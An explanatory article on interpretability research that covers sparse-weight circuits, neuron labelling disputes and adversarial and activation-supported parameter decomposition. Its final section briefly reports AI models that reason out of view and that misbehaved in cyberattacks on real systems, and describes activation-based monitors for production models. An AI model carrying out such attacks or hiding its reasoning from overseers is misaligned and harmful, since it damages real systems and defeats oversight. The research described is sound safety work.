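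Other weights make sense only in context. One weight in OpenAI's quote-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the programs could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

The method removes a weight, runs the model and describes the text on which the predictions changed. This is ablation of single weights rather than reading them directly. Like other ablations, it can miss a weight if other parts of the model compensate for its removal. Sparsity helps because it leaves fewer weights to test and gives more of them a consistent effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions identify when a weight matters but not what it computes.

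### Readable weights are not yet modules

A description of every weight still would not divide a model into modules. Someone could understand all nine weights into the number neuron without knowing which other neurons are in the same module, or whether removing that module would harm only tasks that involve numbers.

The circuits come closer to being modules, because each is a group of parts that performs a task. But Gao and colleagues tested the effect of removing each circuit only on that circuit's own task. A double dissociation would require showing that the model can still close lists without the quote circuit and still close quotes without the list circuit. Gao and colleagues have released their models and circuits, so other researchers could run this test for all 20 tasks.

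The circuits are not clearly structural modules either, because training with sparse weights rewards few connections, not connections that stay inside a group. In the quote circuit, for example, most connections of the main parts play no role in closing quotes.

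## Can the weights of an ordinary language model be read?

Sparse training doesn't directly help with understanding a model that already exists. Nearly all language models in use are dense, meaning few if any of their weights are exactly zero. Even the small four-layer model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has about 28 million weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and a connectivity graph of it would need one line for each.

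A computer could sort through that many lines if each one meant something, but the points they connect often have no clear meaning. Little in training pushes each of the values that a transformer's layers share to represent a single concept, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things.

### Are single neurons really so hard to read?

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activation. Many researchers took results like this as a reason to look for units other than neurons.

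Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this conclusion in an essay in October 2026. He argues that most neurons have one central meaning and that earlier researchers had poor tools or gave up too soon. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026). For the newer model Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is about 90% of neuron "poles", which seem to be the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range.

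The 1.7% and 70% figures are not directly comparable, because having one main meaning is a looser standard than having a short explanation that predicts most of the activation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, makes a similar point about the jump to 90%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. His other objection is that a label for a neuron's main function may not fully describe what the neuron does, since it might do something quite different in combination with others.

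If Cammarata is right, weights between neurons should become easier to interpret, much as they did in InceptionV1 once Voss, Cammarata and colleagues had named its neurons. The names would again depend on activations. This wouldn't cover the attention weights, which don't connect one neuron to another and make up a third of the four-layer model's 28 million weights.

### Many ways to split the same weights

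Parameter decomposition looks for better units inside the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c computes a single number, v_c · h, from the activations h and adds the list u_c, multiplied by that number, to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't account for. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

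The same matrix has many such splits. In the absolute-value network, the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons a, b, c and d split neatly into two subcomponents:

- one reads x1 and writes (1, −1, 0, 0)
- one reads x2 and writes (0, 0, 1, −1)

But another pair adds up to exactly the same weights:

- one reads (x1 + x2)/√2 and writes (1, −1, 1, −1)/√2
- one reads (x1 − x2)/√2 and writes (1, −1, −1, 1)/√2

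The weights don't determine which pair is better, so Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the split that needs the fewest subcomponents on each input. If x2 is often zero when x1 isn't, the method chooses the first pair, because those inputs need only the subcomponent that reads x1. If x1 always equals x2, it chooses the second pair, because x1 − x2 is always zero and its subcomponent is never needed. The network is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the data as well as the weights.

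### The objective

The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), learns the subcomponents while training a second network to predict how much each one matters at each position in a text. This prediction, the causal importance g, ranges from 0 for a subcomponent the model doesn't need to 1 for one it does.

VPD then tests the predictions by ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m and runs the model with the altered weights:

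W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay unchanged. One with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed, and so can Δ. The predictions should stay close to the original ones for every combination the method tries. Closeness is measured by D, the same Σ p log(p/p′) that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used for single weights.

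The full objective has five terms, with β1 to β5 setting their strengths:

loss = β1 D(worst masks found) + β2 D(random masks) + β3 Σ gᵏ + β4 Σ gᵏ log₂(1 + n) + β5 (size of Δ)²

The sums cover every subcomponent and position, and VPD averages them over positions. The exponent k is positive, and n is the total of gᵏ for that subcomponent over the whole batch.

The β3 term rewards using few subcomponents, and the β4 term discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. In the absolute-value network, for example, the subcomponent that reads x1 serves neuron a when x1 is positive and neuron b when x1 is negative. If a batch has four inputs of each kind, this subcomponent contributes 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 before averaging. Splitting it into one subcomponent for a and one for b lowers the total to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6, while the β3 term stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem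 in language models, where some subcomponents appeared to do two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of the number they read.

### Why use an adversary?

Without the tests on other masks, a decomposition could reproduce the model's output without showing how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unimportant everywhere else. Only one component would be active at a time and the output would be perfect, but the components would just be a lookup table. VPD rules this out because it may switch on any of the components marked as unimportant, which here would ruin the output.

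Random masks catch some of these failures but can miss others, because many small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 400 subcomponents judged unimportant each change a score by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With random masks between 0 and 1, their total effect is typically about 0.06. An adversarial mask that keeps all the upward ones and removes all the downward ones raises the score by 2. VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks step by step to make the predictions worse.

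The adversary and the β4 term are the main additions to the two earlier versions of the method, which date from 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) split a network into components that were each as large as the network, which takes too much memory for a big model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) introduced the small subcomponents and the trained predictions of importance, but it was tested only with random masks, and nobody had used it on a full language model.

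### What the four-layer model splits into

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with 67 million weights, then decomposed 24 of its matrices, which hold 28 million of those weights. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each position in a text.

How well these 205 stand in for the model depends on how strict the test is. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training that the model needed to perform as well as they do.

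| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly, but a description that keeps only the important ones performs about as well as the model did less than a tenth of the way through training. Most of the improvement in a model's loss comes early, so the gap is smaller than that fraction suggests, though the description clearly leaves something out.

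The results against an adversary are weaker. D is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks and 25.3 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions are unrelated to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit faint interference between parts that play no practical role. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

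### Reading attention from the pieces

Once the weights are in pieces, a researcher can read some things from them directly. Attention is the best example. Leaving out a fixed scaling, the attention score between a token with activations h and an earlier token with activations h′, τ positions back, is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ (v_q · h)(u_q · R_τ u_k)(v_k · h′)

R_τ is a fixed rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and this distance, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. The other two factors depend on the text.

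In the second layer, one pair has a large middle factor at short distances and a small or negative one at longer distances, in several attention heads. This suggests that the pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed this by ablating the query subcomponent, which sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of this mechanism.

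Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". A key subcomponent responds to "it", and together the two make the model attend from "is" back to "it". This mechanism is rather crude, since it can also link "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Even here, the researchers needed slightly more than the weights. To tell whether a pair raises or lowers attention, they used activations to find the usual sign of the number each subcomponent reads. They labelled the subcomponents by looking at the text where each one mattered.

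### Six parts or 150?

To follow a whole prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model "The princess lost", which it continues with "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction both with and without an adversary.

Without the adversary, they found only six subcomponents. Four carry something like "female" from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary chose which of the discarded subcomponents to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

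With the adversary, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and under attack the probability fell only to 0.443. The six subcomponents are real parts of the mechanism, and removing one of them from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". But they don't explain how the model avoids all the other words it might have predicted. This supports the commenter who proposed testing Drori's circuits with an adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much earlier research on circuits.

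The more faithful account is also much harder to read. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two pathways through the 150 subcomponents and did not try to explain the rest. Some of the 150 may matter only because the adversary makes harsher changes than any that would occur in practice.

A comparison with "The prince lost" is more encouraging, because 95 of the 150 subcomponents also appear in its circuit, at the same positions. The prince circuit is smaller and seems less specific to gender than the princess one, and it predicted "his" when run on the princess sentence. The model may therefore default to "his" unless something marks the subject as female.

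### Are the subcomponents modules?

A single subcomponent is too small to be a structural module, since it belongs to one matrix and isn't a group of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method that clusters subcomponents that tend to matter at the same positions into larger components spanning several matrices. One such component responds to opening angle brackets and has parts in two attention layers. Because the method groups subcomponents by use rather than by strength of connection, the resulting components are closer to functional modules than structural ones. The method can't find groups whose parts work at different positions, as the parts of many attention mechanisms do, and the researchers seldom used it.

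Some ablations had fairly specific effects. When the model had to close an angle bracket, removing two subcomponents lowered the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it may have retained the information that something was open but not which symbol had opened it. This isn't a double dissociation, since it tests only one ability.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that matters at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticon but more elsewhere. They admit choosing this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

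It is also hard to say how much of the structure belongs to the model. VPD assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input and rewards decompositions that fit this assumption, so finding sparse parts doesn't prove that the model is modular. The best evidence that the parts aren't just artifacts of the method is that the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number of subcomponents allowed was varied over an eightfold range. Transcoders, which imitate a model's layers with wider networks that have few active features, used more features whenever more were available. A stable count doesn't guarantee that each run found the same parts, but if the parts were artifacts, the count would probably have grown with the number allowed.

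VPD therefore relies on more than the weights to explain them. It needs a large sample of text, and it ablates parts of the model at every step of training.

### Letting activations choose the split

VPD judges each piece mainly by its effect on the model's final output, which is a weak guide to one matrix in the middle of a deep model. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use the activations around the matrix instead. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a set of features that describe the model's activations and ties one weight component to each feature. The component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. For an input x, the components together produce

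ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c, where g_c is 1 or 0.

Training makes ŷ match the matrix's real output, Wx, and also requires the same few features to reconstruct the activations. The features determine which of the many possible splits to use.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. To measure how coherent a component is, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activate the component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. They also tried to change a chosen feature by removing components from the weights, and compared how selective this was with how selective it was to remove random components. In the last column, 1 means no more selective than random removal.

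| Method | Coherence, GPT-2 small | Coherence, Gemma-2-2B | Coherence, Qwen-3-8B | Selectivity of edits, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| VPD with ASPD's local target | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

VPD did no better than chance on the larger models, and giving it a local target hardly helped. This is a good reason to worry about scaling VPD, although the test differed from the setting VPD was designed for. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. After leaving out subcomponents with very low importance, they found the rest about as coherent as transcoder features. Cao and colleagues also tried leaving out the low-importance subcomponents, but VPD still scored close to chance on the larger models.

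The transcoder's results make it less clear that ASPD succeeds because it ties weights to activation features. On Qwen-3-8B, the transcoder was as coherent as ASPD, and its edits were about as selective before the comparison with random removals (0.050 against 0.053). Much of ASPD's lead in the last column therefore comes from differences in the random baseline.

Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't test them under other combinations of masks. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. But without them, ASPD has less protection against the lookup-table problem. It shows that a sparse set of components can reproduce what the matrix does on typical text, but not that the matrix consists of those components. And because each component switches on with a feature, part of the structure comes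 from the features the method learned.

To connect components into larger mechanisms, Cao and colleagues score each pair by multiplying two numbers. One is u₁ · v₂, which is computed from the weights and measures how well the first component's output matches what the second reads. The other is the average signal that the first component sends while the second is active, which requires running the model. In GPT-2 small, they used these scores to trace the task with Mary and John through 442,368 components. Removing one pair of components from an attention head largely suppressed the attention pattern that earlier researchers had linked to the task. This is good causal evidence for that pair, but the researchers already knew which heads to look at, so it doesn't show that they could have found the circuit without that knowledge.

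### Borrowing a readable model

Cao and colleagues consider the interpretability of Yan and colleagues' sparse weight decomposition limited, although they did not include it in their main comparison. Splitting weights into sparse factors makes the connections in a circuit easier to list, but those connections aren't necessarily meaningful, even when there are few of them.

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside the dense model, without changing the dense model's weights, and add "bridges" that translate activations from each model into the other's. A researcher can then change an understandable part of the sparse model, translate the change and see whether the dense model responds as expected. Early results were promising, but any modules found this way are parts of the sparse model. They explain the dense model only as far as the translation preserves what the dense model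 does, and checking that again requires activations and interventions.

### A change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

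One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate cases where its models misbehaved, such as cyberattacks on real systems. Those investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted, which fixed weights alone can't show.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are working better. Anthropic already bases monitors for production models on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
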